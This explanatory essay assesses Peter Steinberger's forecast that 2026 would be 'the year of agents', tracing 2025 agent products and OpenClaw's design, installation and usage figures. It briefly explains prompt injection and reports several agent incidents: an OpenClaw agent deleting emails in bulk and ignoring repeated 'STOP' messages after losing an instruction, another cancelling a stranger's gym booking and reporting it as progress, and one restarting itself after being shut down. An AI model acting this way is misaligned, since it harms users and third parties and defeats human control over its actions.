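# Peter Steinberger's March 2026 forecast of a "year of agents"

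## What Steinberger said in Tokyo and what would make it true

Peter Steinberger is an Austrian programmer who built OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI system send emails, fill in web forms and run other software on its user's behalf. Such programs are called AI agents. In an interview with the news agency AFP in Tokyo on 30 March 2026, he called 2026 "the year of agents" and said people would see much more of AI as a personal assistant before the year ended.

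The interview, Katie Forster's *AI agent future is coming, OpenClaw creator tells AFP*, took place at ClawCon, a gathering for OpenClaw enthusiasts. Newspapers carried it the same day, including Dawn, as *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming* (2026). ClawCon's page for the evening counts 690 attendees. Many dressed as lobsters, the program's symbol. They watched demonstrations on a stage while experts helped people install their own agents. Entry was free, and the organisers deliberately did not screen guests by their profiles on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, so they did not mean it to be a developers' conference. But the guests had all given up a Monday evening for one piece of software, which made them a poor guide to what everybody else wanted.

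### Who Steinberger is and whom he works for

Steinberger grew up in rural Austria and studied software engineering in Vienna. In 2011 he started PSPDFKit, a toolkit that other companies build into their products to display PDF files. According to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026), he left the business in 2023 with a reported €100 million and no longer wanted to write code. He returned to programming in April 2025, when he found that AI tools could do the repetitive parts. That November he built the first version of OpenClaw in about an hour by connecting the messaging app WhatsApp to an existing coding tool. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had expected the big AI laboratories to make such an assistant and "was annoyed that it didn't exist" (*Transcript for OpenClaw*).

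On 15 February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI gains if personal agents spread. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected Steinberger's work to "quickly become core to our product offerings". Citizen Digital's *OpenAI hires creator of 'OpenClaw' AI agent tool* (2026) reports that only a small percentage of OpenAI's nearly one billion users were paying, which left the company looking for new revenue. OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Gizmodo (2026) described a conventional wisdom that ChatGPT was for ordinary people to chat with, while Claude was for serious coding and business automation.

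OpenAI earns nothing directly from OpenClaw. An independent non-profit foundation runs the project, and OpenClaw describes OpenAI as one of several donors, with no control over it. Steinberger told Fridman that he did not take the job for the money, which is believable, since he had already sold a company. None of this makes his forecast wrong, but it does mean that his claim of rising demand needs evidence other than his word.

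### One errand, from chatbot to personal agent

OpenClaw had checked Steinberger in for his flight to Tokyo, and the errand is small enough to show what the various terms mean.

All of these programs use a language model, a trained AI system that reads text and produces text, including instructions to other software. A chatbot uses the model to answer its user but does nothing elsewhere on the user's behalf. If a traveller asks about checking in for a flight, it explains when check-in opens and where to click, and the traveller does the rest. An AI agent told to check the traveller in opens the airline's website, enters the booking reference, reads the response, picks a seat and saves the boarding pass. The model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, rather than following steps written in advance, so it can carry on when the airline has moved a button or added a question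 about luggage.

A coding agent does this kind of work on software. It writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and fixes the program. For the flight, it might write a small script that checks the traveller in whenever check-in opens. "General agent" is Steinberger's term for one that takes on any kind of task, so the same program that handled the check-in can dispute a hotel bill the next day. A personal agent is a general agent that works for one person, with access to that person's accounts, messages or files. It already has the flight details from the confirmation email, and it may send the boarding pass to the traveller's phone without being asked.

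That access creates a risk of prompt injection, in which someone places text in an email or web page and the agent obeys it as an instruction.

### The wording of the forecast

Steinberger began by conceding that AI was not yet, in Forster's paraphrase, a ubiquitous personal assistant for ordinary people. He then predicted that people would see "much more of that" in 2026, since it was "the year of agents". He also acknowledged that there were "still some things we need to do to make it better".

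"Ubiquitous" and "ordinary people" are therefore the reporter's words, and the "that" in Steinberger's sentence refers to something he may have phrased differently. The reporter's reading is still probably fair. When Steinberger joined OpenAI, he wrote on his website that he wanted to bring agents to everyone and that his next mission was "to build an agent that even my mum can use". He thought this would take a much broader change, more thought about safety, and access to the newest models.

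He did not tell AFP which things still needed improving. He had been more specific and more cautious a few days earlier in an interview with Bloomberg, which survives in a retranslated version, *Interview with the founder of OpenClaw* (Ghaffary, 2026). He accepted that no company could yet bring personal agents to the general public. One obstacle he described was getting agents to deal with each other safely. His agent at work would sometimes need information from his agent at home, but the home agent must not reveal private matters, and OpenAI's internal data must not end up on his own devices. The two interviews are consistent only if "much more" means well short of everyone.

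Steinberger also told AFP that 2023 to 2024 belonged to ChatGPT and 2025 to the coding agent, and that 2026 was "going to be the year of the general agent". The first two differ greatly in scale. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had nearly a billion users in early 2026. Its coding agent, Codex, had a little over 2 million a week in March, according to Ghaffary, even after the supposed year of the coding agent. Codex had competitors, so the total for coding agents was larger, but it would take a great many competitors to close a gap of several hundredfold. For 2026 to be the year of the general agent, a few million keen users might be enough by the standard of 2025, but it would take hundreds of millions to match ChatGPT's scale.

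### The reasons he gave and the ones he left out

Steinberger offered AFP two reasons for his confidence. Demand was ramping up, and more developers were now "making the future happen".

The evidence of demand was real but came mostly from programmers. By early February OpenClaw had more than 145,000 stars on GitHub, according to Roytburg, and by 26 March it had more than 325,000, according to Fudan University's *The Global Expansion of Open-Source AI Agents and the EU's Industrial Dilemma* (2026). A star is a one-click bookmark, given mostly by programmers, and does not show that anybody ran the program. In March, Ghaffary found students, office workers and pensioners trying OpenClaw in China, while in the United States it had caught on with developers and early users but not with the general public. Some American companies were restricting it over security concerns.

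His second reason, that more developers were building, is the best supported. Steinberger told Fridman that people who had never written software were sending in changes to OpenClaw's code, and companies were rushing to sell easier versions of it. But not every company had delivered what it promised. One had paid $70 million for the web address ai.com and promised an OpenClaw that needed no technical skill. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in February that visitors to the site could only reserve a name, and said it looked like vaporware.

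This reason also fits awkwardly with Steinberger's own preferences. He told AFP that he worried about the companies making installation simpler. He had deliberately kept it difficult so that people would stop and learn about AI's mistakes and prompt injection before they began. That is a reasonable safety measure, but it also keeps out the ordinary people in his forecast. The project later made installation easier, as InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported in September.

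The forecast depends most on the third premise, that what worked for code will carry over to other tasks. In Tokyo he left this implicit in his ranking of the years, but he had told Fridman outright in February that someone who gets really good at coding has to be good at solving problems in general, and that the skill "just maps into other domains". His evidence came from a trip to Marrakesh, where he sent his agent a voice message out of habit, forgetting that he had never built support for audio. The agent received a file with no extension. Though nobody had taught it any of these steps, it inspected the first bytes, recognised an audio format, converted the file with a program already on the computer, found a key to OpenAI's services, sent the recording off for transcription and answered the question.

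The story is impressive, but every problem in it was a computing problem. It shows that coding skill helps when an errand comes down to operating software, as many do, including flight check-in. It is much weaker evidence about errands that depend on judgement, such as deciding whether an airline's refund offer is fair. OpenAI still went on to act on the premise. By August 2026 it had merged Codex into ChatGPT and was opening its coding abilities to all users, as the head of Codex explained in an interview that 许 summarised in *OpenAI高管预判*.

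For the premise to deliver what Steinberger forecast, several other things have to be true that he did not mention to AFP.

- Everyday tasks must give an agent something like the feedback that code gives. A coding agent can run its program, see it fail and try again at almost no cost. An agent that emails the wrong person gets no error message and often cannot take the email back.
- Other companies must let agents in. A programmer's files sit on the programmer's own machine, whereas check-in happens on the airline's website. Steinberger knew the problem well, having taken down a tool for reading Twitter at the company's request. His answer to Fridman was that blocking only slows agents down, because they can click through a website as a person would. That may hold for one enthusiast, but it is a shaky foundation for a product with millions of users.
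- People must be willing to hand over their inboxes and bank details, and soon, since the forecast had nine months to run.

The last of these looks the hardest. The first two are largely engineering and negotiation problems, which companies can spend money on.

### Four tests for December

"The year of agents" is a slogan that no observation could refute. The writer John Battelle had predicted that 2025 would not be the year agents took off, and he considered himself proved right. But on 23 March 2026 he wrote in *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* (Battelle, 2026) that agents now seemed to be everywhere. If that impression is enough to make the slogan true, it was already true when Steinberger spoke in Tokyo a week later.

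Steinberger's checkable claim is that ordinary people will see much more of AI personal assistants in 2026. It breaks down into four tests, each comparing early December with the end of March.

1. Many more people use a personal agent. The number to look for is active users, meaning people who used a product at least once in a stated period, such as a week. Downloads, stars and registrations all run higher than that. So does the number of people whose familiar app has acquired an agent feature they never touch.
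2. They keep using it. Retention is the share of new users who are still using a product a stated number of days later. A program that becomes famous overnight attracts plenty of people who install it, try two things and forget about it, and a count taken in the wrong week will include them all.
3. They are not mainly technical people. This is the "ordinary people" part of the forecast, or the part about Steinberger's mother. An agent that needs an expert standing by during installation, as at ClawCon, does not pass.
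4. The agent finishes the tasks it is given. For the flight, that means the right passenger on the right flight with a boarding pass on the phone, and no extra charge for a seat that nobody asked for.

The fourth test needs separate evidence, because popularity is a bad guide to reliability. Steinberger told Ghaffary that the coding agents he first tried, a year earlier, succeeded only about 30% of the time, and that he was thrilled with them anyway. Someone who misses a flight because of an agent's mistake will probably be less forgiving than an enthusiast.

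The four tests also have to hold for the same people and the same products. If only programmers used a reliable agent while everybody used a chatbot, there could be some evidence for each test, but this would not be what Steinberger described.

The first test is easy if it requires "much more" use of agents and hard if it requires them to be "ubiquitous". Suppose one adult in a thousand used a personal agent in March. Tenfold growth by December would clearly be much more, but 99 adults in 100 would still be without one. From a start that low, a single popular release could satisfy the forecast. ChatGPT, with nearly one billion users, had reached only about one person in eight worldwide more than three years after its launch. Steinberger committed himself to "much more" and said agents were not yet ubiquitous, so it would be unfair to fault him because most people still had no agent in December.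 He also deserves little credit for growth alone, since the forecast had a real chance of failing only on the third and fourth tests.

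## The same forecast made for 2025

Before OpenAI hired Steinberger, its executives had already called 2025 the year of agents. That year is over, so anyone can check how their forecast, which was very similar to his, turned out.

### The forecasters and the doubters

In *Reflections*, a blog post from early January 2025, Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". On 6 January Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at CES, the electronics show in Las Vegas, that "the age of AI Agentics is here". He called AI agents a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity, as Seipel reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI agents are ‘a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity’* (2025).

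Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made the forecast closest to the one Steinberger would make in Tokyo. At Davos on 21 January, he said ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you" in 2025, according to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). His examples were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and he said there was "no question" that OpenAI would be able to do them. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said "2025 is the year of agents" and insisted that this was not "vapor ware", TelecomTalk reported.

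Altman committed himself to very little by saying "may." Weil's claim was firmer, but it concerned what ChatGPT would be able to do. OpenAI released a product with roughly that ability two days later. Neither man said how many people would use agents. Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on and OpenAI sells the agents, so all four speakers had a commercial interest in the forecast, as Steinberger did a year later.

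Battelle, who had predicted in December 2024 that agents would not take off, wrote that agents that book travel, negotiate insurance bills or manage calendars "simply will not work" if they depend on the business models of the big technology companies. He got the outcome right, but the events of 2025 don't support his reason well. DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Priceline and Uber all worked with OpenAI on its first agent, and the agent's problems were more basic than business models.

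Willison also began 2025 predicting that agents were not going to happen. By October he had changed his mind and accepted 2025 as the year of agents. The next day he came across the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, in which Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry" and that this was instead the decade of agents.

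Karpathy used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive. But he compared an agent to an employee or an intern, and as employees "they just don't work". They could not operate a computer well enough, and they did not remember what people told them. He admitted that his figure of ten years was an intuition from about fifteen years in the field. Willison (2025), in a post under the same title, replied that Karpathy was using a different definition. He agreed that agents that replace a person were definitely not arriving in 2025, but said that coding agents were already there.

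### Operator and ChatGPT agent

After Weil's remarks, OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, as Willison noted in *Introducing Operator*. The user typed in a task, and Operator carried it out in its own web browser. It took a screenshot, worked out the next step, clicked or typed with a virtual mouse and keyboard, and took another screenshot. Because it used websites as people do, it needed no special connection to each one.

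Operator also needed a good deal of supervision. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it handed the browser back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. It asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email. It refused banking transactions and had trouble managing calendars. Axios (2025) wrote that the launch offered only "slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order grocery deliveries".

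OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) gives success rates for the model behind Operator. The model completed 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager, which are mostly simple and use live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps. On WebArena, which uses imitation shops and forums, it completed 58.1%, compared with 78.2% for people. On OSWorld, where tasks involve a whole computer, not just a browser, it completed 38.1%, compared with 72.4% for people. OpenAI also ran a few individual tasks ten times each.

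| Errand | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Write a grocery list in the app Todoist | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of 1990s hits | 10 |
| Find a London concert hall for 150 people, with hints about the site's filters | 8 |
| Find the same hall without the hints | 3 |
| Find a Seattle townhouse that meets a budget and several other conditions | 3 |

OpenAI picked these errands to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so their average score isn't meaningful. Operator wrote a shopping list correctly every time but usually failed when it had to satisfy several conditions at once. The hints raised its score on the concert hall errand from 3 to 8, but a customer who knows which filters to set has already done a fair part of the work.

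On 17 July OpenAI merged Operator into a more capable product, ChatGPT agent. It could browse, run code and edit spreadsheets on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and isolated from others. Users could also let it look things up in Gmail and other apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested having it plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, book a trip or arrange a dinner party. It still asked permission before buying anything and needed the user to log in to websites.

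Only paying customers could use ChatGPT agent. Most got 40 requests a month, while Pro subscribers got 400. OpenAI has since withdrawn it and directs users to its successor, ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

### How many people used them, and how well they worked

The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* cites a person with knowledge of the project, who said ChatGPT agent peaked at four million weekly paying users around its launch. That was about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying customers and 0.6% of its 680 million weekly users. A few months later, the agent had fewer than one million weekly paying users. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

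OpenAI had also wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. If the goal was 10% of all users, OpenAI could not reach it while selling the agent only to the 5% who paid. If the goal was 10% of paying users, OpenAI met it only briefly.

These figures come from one anonymous source and do not measure retention directly. But if four million people used the agent in its best week and fewer than one million did later, at least three in four of the original users had stopped using it weekly.

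The Information's source said people were not quite sure how to use a general-purpose agent that browsed the web. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that ChatGPT agent had problems with speed, reliability and security, and that some customers did not know it existed. These explanations probably overlap, since it is hard to think of a use for an assistant that has to be supervised. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

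When the investment firm Radical Ventures graded its predictions for 2025, it found no serious mainstream adoption of any consumer web agent, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's browser, Comet. It concluded that the agents worked well in demos but were not reliable enough for everyday use.

2025 clearly fails the test of use. It probably also fails the test of finished tasks, at least for tasks harder than making a shopping list, though the evidence is thinner. The success rates above date from January, and OpenAI reported that the July agent did better on WebArena.

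### Why coding agents became useful first

The year went much better for programmers. Newport writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's Codex had become adept in the years before 2025, and that it seemed natural that the skill would spread to other work. His dates are wrong. Claude Code appeared only in February 2025, and Codex slightly later, according to Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*. Altman, Huang and Weil made their forecasts before either product was released, so unlike Steinberger, they could not generalise from them.

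Karpathy's explanation for why code came first is that a model can become very good at a task if it can practise it. He named three conditions for practice, in a passage Willison quoted in November 2025: the model must be able to start again from the same point, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Programming meets all three. A company can give a model a broken program and a set of tests, let it try a repair, see within seconds whether the tests pass, restore the original files and repeat. Training then reinforces whatever worked. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes Karpathy's general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to automate.

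The same features help while the agent works, and the programmer can also tell when the result is bad. Karpathy found coding agents "net unhelpful" on his own project, nanochat, because they kept mistaking his unusual code for the ordinary kind. He knew the code well enough to notice their mistakes, and he continued to use agents for routine work.

There may also be a commercial reason. A commenter on Newport's essay thought coding agents appealed to executives hoping to cut staff, while browser agents mainly helped consumers. That would explain where companies put their effort, but not why an agent got stuck on a menu despite OpenAI's funding.

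Willison dates the real change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Each model was only slightly better than its predecessor, but he says coding agents, which had often made mistakes, then became reliable enough for everyday work. Many programmers discovered this over the December holidays, when they had time to experiment. This is one experienced user's judgement, not a measurement, and Karpathy was already using the agents daily in October.

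A small improvement could make such a difference because error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 36% of such tasks, and raising that to 99% lets it finish about 82%. Real coding agents do better than this because they can notice and repair mistakes.

### What a flight booking lacks

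Booking a flight also takes about twenty steps, and some of them are as easy to check as code. A program can confirm that the dates and the passenger's name are right, but no test can confirm that the traveller would rather have paid €40 more to avoid leaving at six in the morning, so the agent has to know that already or ask.

Practice is also harder, because a model cannot train by buying ten thousand real tickets. Companies can build imitation websites, like those in WebArena, but real websites vary and change. OpenAI found that Operator struggled with pages unlike those in its training, and it succeeded in only 4 out of 10 attempts to format text in an unfamiliar editor.

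Mistakes are also harder to undo when booking travel than when programming. A programmer can restore yesterday's files for free, but a traveller with the wrong non-refundable ticket has lost the fare. An approval request before payment prevents most of these mistakes, but only if the traveller reads the details carefully, and it takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save. An agent may save a programmer hours on a task that needs two interruptions, but it may save someone booking a flight only fifteen minutes, and that person has to be there for the login and payment anyway.

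Travellers are experts only on what they want. That helps them judge the final itinerary, but not notice that the agent failed to tick a filter and missed the cheaper flight.

None of these obstacles is permanent, and they affect some errands more than others. For example, checking in for a flight is much more like coding than choosing the flight is.

### How much 2025 counts against 2026

Weil was right that ChatGPT would be able to run errands, and OpenAI put the agent inside one of the most popular apps in the world, but even most of the paying customers who tried it stopped using it. This is a reason to distrust the slogan, particularly from OpenAI. The more useful lesson is that people may not keep using an agent even when it is capable and easy to access.

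Defenders of the 2026 forecast can reply that one failed year is weak evidence when capability is rising fast. Coding agents are their best example. A sceptic who tried them on nanochat in October 2025 could have dismissed them a few weeks before Willison found them reliable. A technology that must reach a certain level of reliability to be useful will disappoint people every year until it does, so past disappointments are a poor guide to when it will succeed. Radical Ventures itself thought the breakthrough might come in 2026.

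The reply is good as far as finishing tasks is concerned, but someone could use it equally well to excuse a failure in 2026 or 2027. Karpathy told Patel that researchers had pursued agents too early several times before. One attempt was his own project at OpenAI, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages, years before the models were good enough.

The reply is less convincing about whether people will use agents. Better models do not by themselves persuade people to hand over their passwords, and the best models do not reach everybody. Most of the people in Steinberger's forecast have the free version. Karpathy later observed, in a remark that Willison quoted, that OpenAI's free voice assistant still fumbled very easy questions while its most expensive coding agent could spend an hour reorganising an entire codebase.

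What happened in 2025 therefore seems to be evidence against the claim that ordinary people would take up agents within nine months, but much weaker evidence against the claim that agents would become good. It is also a reason to be careful with any count from a product's first weeks, such as the four million for ChatGPT agent.

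## How OpenClaw works and how many people used it

OpenClaw runs on a computer that its user owns or rents, and it sends text to whichever language model the user has chosen. This gives users a lot of control, but no single company sees all of OpenClaw's use, so nobody knows exactly how many people used it. OpenAI could count the users of ChatGPT agent because that agent ran on OpenAI's own computers.

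### From WhatsApp relay to foundation

OpenClaw changed names several times in its first ten weeks. Willison (2026) traced the changes in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* by running a script over the project's history. Steinberger saved the first version of the code on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, short for WhatsApp Relay. It did little more than send, receive and automatically answer WhatsApp messages. He renamed it CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in January, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The project's front page first described it as a "Personal AI Assistant" on 19 December.

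Few people noticed it at first. Steinberger later told an audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator that this changed around New Year's Eve, when he put his agent on a Discord chat server and strangers tried to hack it. According to Summify's *Peter Steinberger*, a machine-made summary of the talk, he shut the agent down after a long night and went to bed. It restarted itself, and in the morning he found hundreds of messages and saw that the agent had kept working without him, though it had done no harm. A post on the technology forum Hacker News attracted many more people in late January, according to *Agents Unleashed*, and Fortune (2026) reported a peak of two million visitors in a week.

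In February, Steinberger promised to hand the project to a foundation. In July the foundation described itself as an American non-profit with ten full-time staff, and OpenClaw named the University of Michigan as its largest donor. The licence lets anyone copy and change the code for free. The foundation is legally independent of OpenAI, but Steinberger still makes the project's technical decisions and also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements the two share.

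### The parts of OpenClaw

The central part is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously in the background on the user's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it holds all the connections to messaging apps, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. The user writes to the agent in one of these apps. By default the Gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and the user must approve a new device before it can join. An approved phone can give the agent access to its camera, location or screen recordings.

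The Gateway sends the conversation to a language model that the user picks, which can be a large one run by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or a smaller one on the user's own computer. The model replies with text for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the Gateway runs it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model has nothing more to do.

When Willison asked his copy of OpenClaw in February to list its tools, it could read, write and edit files, run commands, search the web, fetch pages and control a browser. Running commands is probably the most powerful of these abilities, because it lets OpenClaw use every other program on the computer. For example, OpenClaw can search Gmail without a special feature if the user has installed a command-line program that does this.

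OpenClaw gives the agent a separate browser profile for browsing, tinted orange so that the user can tell it from their everyday one. In this profile, the agent can open tabs, read pages, click and type without access to the accounts in the user's own browser. The user can instead connect the agent to their normal signed-in Chrome session, which avoids logging in again but gives the agent access to every account open in that session.

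A language model keeps no memory between conversations, so OpenClaw saves information in ordinary text files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes three main kinds: a file for the user's preferences, a file for lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file for each day's working notes. The agent loads the first two at the start of a session and searches the older daily notes when needed. A scheduled job called "dreaming" moves useful material from the daily notes into long-term memory. Users can correct mistakes by editing the files, which is harder to do when the memory is stored on a company's servers.

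A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw replaces the conversation so far with a summary, a process called compaction. It first reminds the agent to save anything important to the memory files, but it relies on the model to choose the right things to save.

OpenClaw can also act without a message from its user. Its older documentation describes "heartbeats", which wake the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, to check whether anything needs attention. Newer documentation treats these wake-ups as ordinary automations that the user can edit or delete. Jobs that must happen at an exact time go into a separate schedule. Willison thought scheduling and the ability to control one's own computer from a phone were the two features that made this kind of program so attractive. In February Anthropic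 added scheduled tasks to its general agent, Cowork, but they ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open.

The last part is the skill, an add-on that gives an agent instructions, and sometimes code, for a particular task. The United Nations University (UNU) notes that the format also works with some coding agents, and that users who cannot find a suitable skill can describe the task and have the agent draft one. By about the start of March, people had published more than 5,700 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's online catalogue, according to a press release from OpenClawd, a vendor of OpenClaw services.

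### A flight check-in from message to boarding pass

Suppose a traveller messages OpenClaw on WhatsApp two days before a flight, asking it to check them in as soon as check-in opens and to choose an aisle seat without paying for one. OpenClaw's documentation does not cover this example, but OpenClaw's parts would work together roughly as follows.

1. The Gateway receives the WhatsApp message. If the computer is asleep or the Gateway has crashed, the message gets no answer. This was not a rare problem: TechSpot found users complaining through July that the Gateway would not start after updates.

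2. The Gateway sends the request to the model, along with the traveller's preferences and a list of tools. It reports that it has accepted the job before the agent has done any of it, so an early acknowledgement means very little.

3. The agent searches the traveller's email for the booking. It needs the reference, the surname, the airline and the departure time. It can go wrong here if there are two trips in the same week, or if the airline changed the flight in a later email that the search missed. A malicious email could also contain a prompt injection.

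4. Check-in is not open yet, so the agent creates a scheduled task. A scheduled task can run in a session of its own, separate from the WhatsApp conversation, so the agent has to write the whole request into it. If it writes "check in and choose an aisle seat" and leaves out the ban on paying, the agent that wakes up the next day may never see the ban. It can also get the time zone wrong.

5. At the set time, the agent opens the airline's website in its own browser and enters the reference and surname. If the site insists on an account, the traveller should have signed in beforehand by hand. OpenClaw's *Browser login* warns that automated logins often set off a website's defences against bots and can lock the account. A passkey, which replaces a password with a fingerprint or similar check, may also bring up a dialog that blocks the agent's clicks.

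6. The agent reads the page, chooses a seat, clicks, and reads the page again. It has to recognise which aisle seats are free of charge and refuse the insurance and the extra luggage. If there are only middle seats left without a fee, it should either take one or ask, and the traveller's message did not say which.

7. The agent downloads the boarding pass, and the Gateway sends it through WhatsApp with a short confirmation. The confirmation is the model's own account of what happened, so the traveller should open the pass and check the name, date and seat.

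8. Afterwards, the agent can save what it learned about the airline's website as a note or a skill. This makes the next check-in faster, at least until the airline redesigns the page.

OpenClaw has some protection against doing things twice. A program that asks the Gateway to send a message must attach a unique label, so that if the connection drops and the program tries again, the Gateway can recognise the repeat. This works only inside OpenClaw, so if an airline's payment page freezes and the agent clicks a second time, the airline's own system has to catch the duplicate.

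Most of these failures would waste a few minutes of the traveller's time or result in a worse seat. Losing an instruction can cause more serious trouble, as happened to Summer Yue in February. Yue told OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent started deleting emails in bulk. Yue wrote "Stop don't do anything" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" from a phone, but the agent carried on, and Yue had to run to the Mac mini hosting it.

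OpenClaw's documentation now warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and recommends approval settings for anything important. With these settings, the software blocks an action until the user approves it, even if the model no longer has the user's instructions. For a check-in, the simplest protection is not to give the agent a payment card.

An agent can also remember the goal but pursue it in a way the user would never have chosen. In August an Australian asked OpenClaw to get a place in a morning gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the first person on the waiting list and reported that its user had moved from fourth to third. Someone counting finished tasks could easily count that as progress.

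### What it took to install and run

To install the early versions, users had to type a string of settings at the command line and supply an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's model at the key owner's expense. 凤凰网's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), a critical article from China whose title means roughly "The father of the lobster, trapped inside the lobster", says that anyone without enough computing knowledge could more or less give up on installing it. An installer script later took over some of the work. According to OpenClaw's *Install*, the script identifies the operating system, fetches Node (the free software that OpenClaw runs on) and starts the setup. Willison took the extra precaution of running OpenClaw inside Docker, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. The number of possible settings also grew, to about 9,500 by Steinberger's count.

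The software is free, but users pay for the model and need a computer that stays on. Some used a machine they already had. Others bought a small one for it, partly to keep the agent away from their files, and *Agents Unleashed* reported that Mac minis sold out. When Karpathy bought one in February, the shop assistant said they were "selling like hotcakes and everyone is confused". That month, shares in Raspberry Pi, which makes even cheaper computers, rose by as much as 42% in two days. The press partly attributed the rise to OpenClaw, but Raspberry Pi's chief executive had also just bought shares in the company.

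The cost of the model varied much more. In the early months most users ran OpenClaw on Claude, many through a flat-rate subscription, according to 凤凰网. On 4 April Anthropic told subscribers that their plans no longer covered use through outside tools such as OpenClaw, and that they would have to buy a discounted usage bundle or pay by the amount of text. 凤凰网 says this multiplied users' costs. Steinberger admitted that tuning OpenClaw so closely to Anthropic's models had been a strategic mistake. Summify names OpenAI as the company that cut off subscriptions, but this is probably an error in the summary, since 凤凰网 gives the dates and terms of Anthropic's decision.

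An agent that wakes up by itself costs money even when no one is using it. Waking every 30 minutes means 48 wake-ups a day, or 1,440 in a 30-day month. At two cents each, the user would pay about $29 a month before asking for anything. The real price could be much higher or lower, depending on the model and how many notes the agent reads each time. Running a model on the user's own computer avoids this charge, but it requires better hardware and the model is usually less capable.

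Steinberger reportedly spends $10 million a month on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. He uses them to build software, and someone who wants help with email and flights would use a tiny fraction as many.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 31 August 2026, after nearly seven weeks without a release, a long gap for a project that had put out 106 in the previous 230 days. The team said in its announcement that it had set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, but could do neither properly without changing almost everything else. The release contained changes from 933 contributors, which made up about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted.

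For a newcomer, the biggest difference was the setup. The installer now searches the computer for model access the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a local model. It checks that the chosen model can answer before saving the choice. The user then goes straight into a conversation with the agent, where they can finish the configuration. The team's example of a good first job was to watch an inbox for emails from the children's school and send a Telegram message when homework was due.

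Version 2.0 also lets several people work with one agent. The owner can allow another person to read the session, make suggestions, write drafts or take part fully. The agent can now ask for a password through a masked form, so that the password never enters the chat or reaches the model. An approval for an automation now expires if the automation starts to behave differently. But sandboxing, which confines the agent to a walled-off part of the computer, is still off by default, so a user who keeps the default settings is trusting the model with the whole machine.

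InfoQ found that the upgrade left some existing users with lost automations or a broken Gateway. The change to how OpenClaw stores conversations makes it hard to go back to an older version, so the project advises making a backup before upgrading.

These changes bring OpenClaw closer to the people Steinberger had in mind in Tokyo, but they arrived late. TechSpot judged that by then most people had moved on to agents that did 80% of the same work inside an app they already paid for. 凤凰网 similarly complained that other agents already had nearly all the new features. TechSpot thought OpenClaw's remaining advantage was ownership, since users keep the hardware, the data and the choice of model. That matters a great deal to some people, but probably less than convenience does to the general public.

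### Downloads went up while interest went down

Most public figures for OpenClaw come from GitHub and npm, the registry that supplies the program to users' computers, and they seem to contradict each other. 凤凰网 reports that visits fell from a peak of about 28.8 million to 14.2 million in April, and to under 10 million by late August. It describes these in one place as visits to the GitHub page, but elsewhere it credits the first two numbers to the research firm 非凡产研 and calls them only visits to OpenClaw, so it is uncertain what the firm measured.

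The same article says that weekly npm downloads peaked in mid-March at over 1.5 million and had long since returned to their pre-craze level. This cannot be right, because DepScope's *openclaw* (2026), a page that copies the registry's own count, lists 3,064,463 downloads in a week for a version that came out in June, about twice the supposed peak. In July OpenClaw's foundation wrote of "4.5 million new claws being born every week", which presumably also means downloads. Steinberger told Y Combinator that the peak was 4.7 million. The security company Snyk gives an undated figure of 1.6 million, which must be from after 26 March, because OpenClaw had more stars at the time of Snyk's figure than Fudan University counted on that day.

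| Time | Weekly npm downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About the start of March | 1.5 million | OpenClawd |
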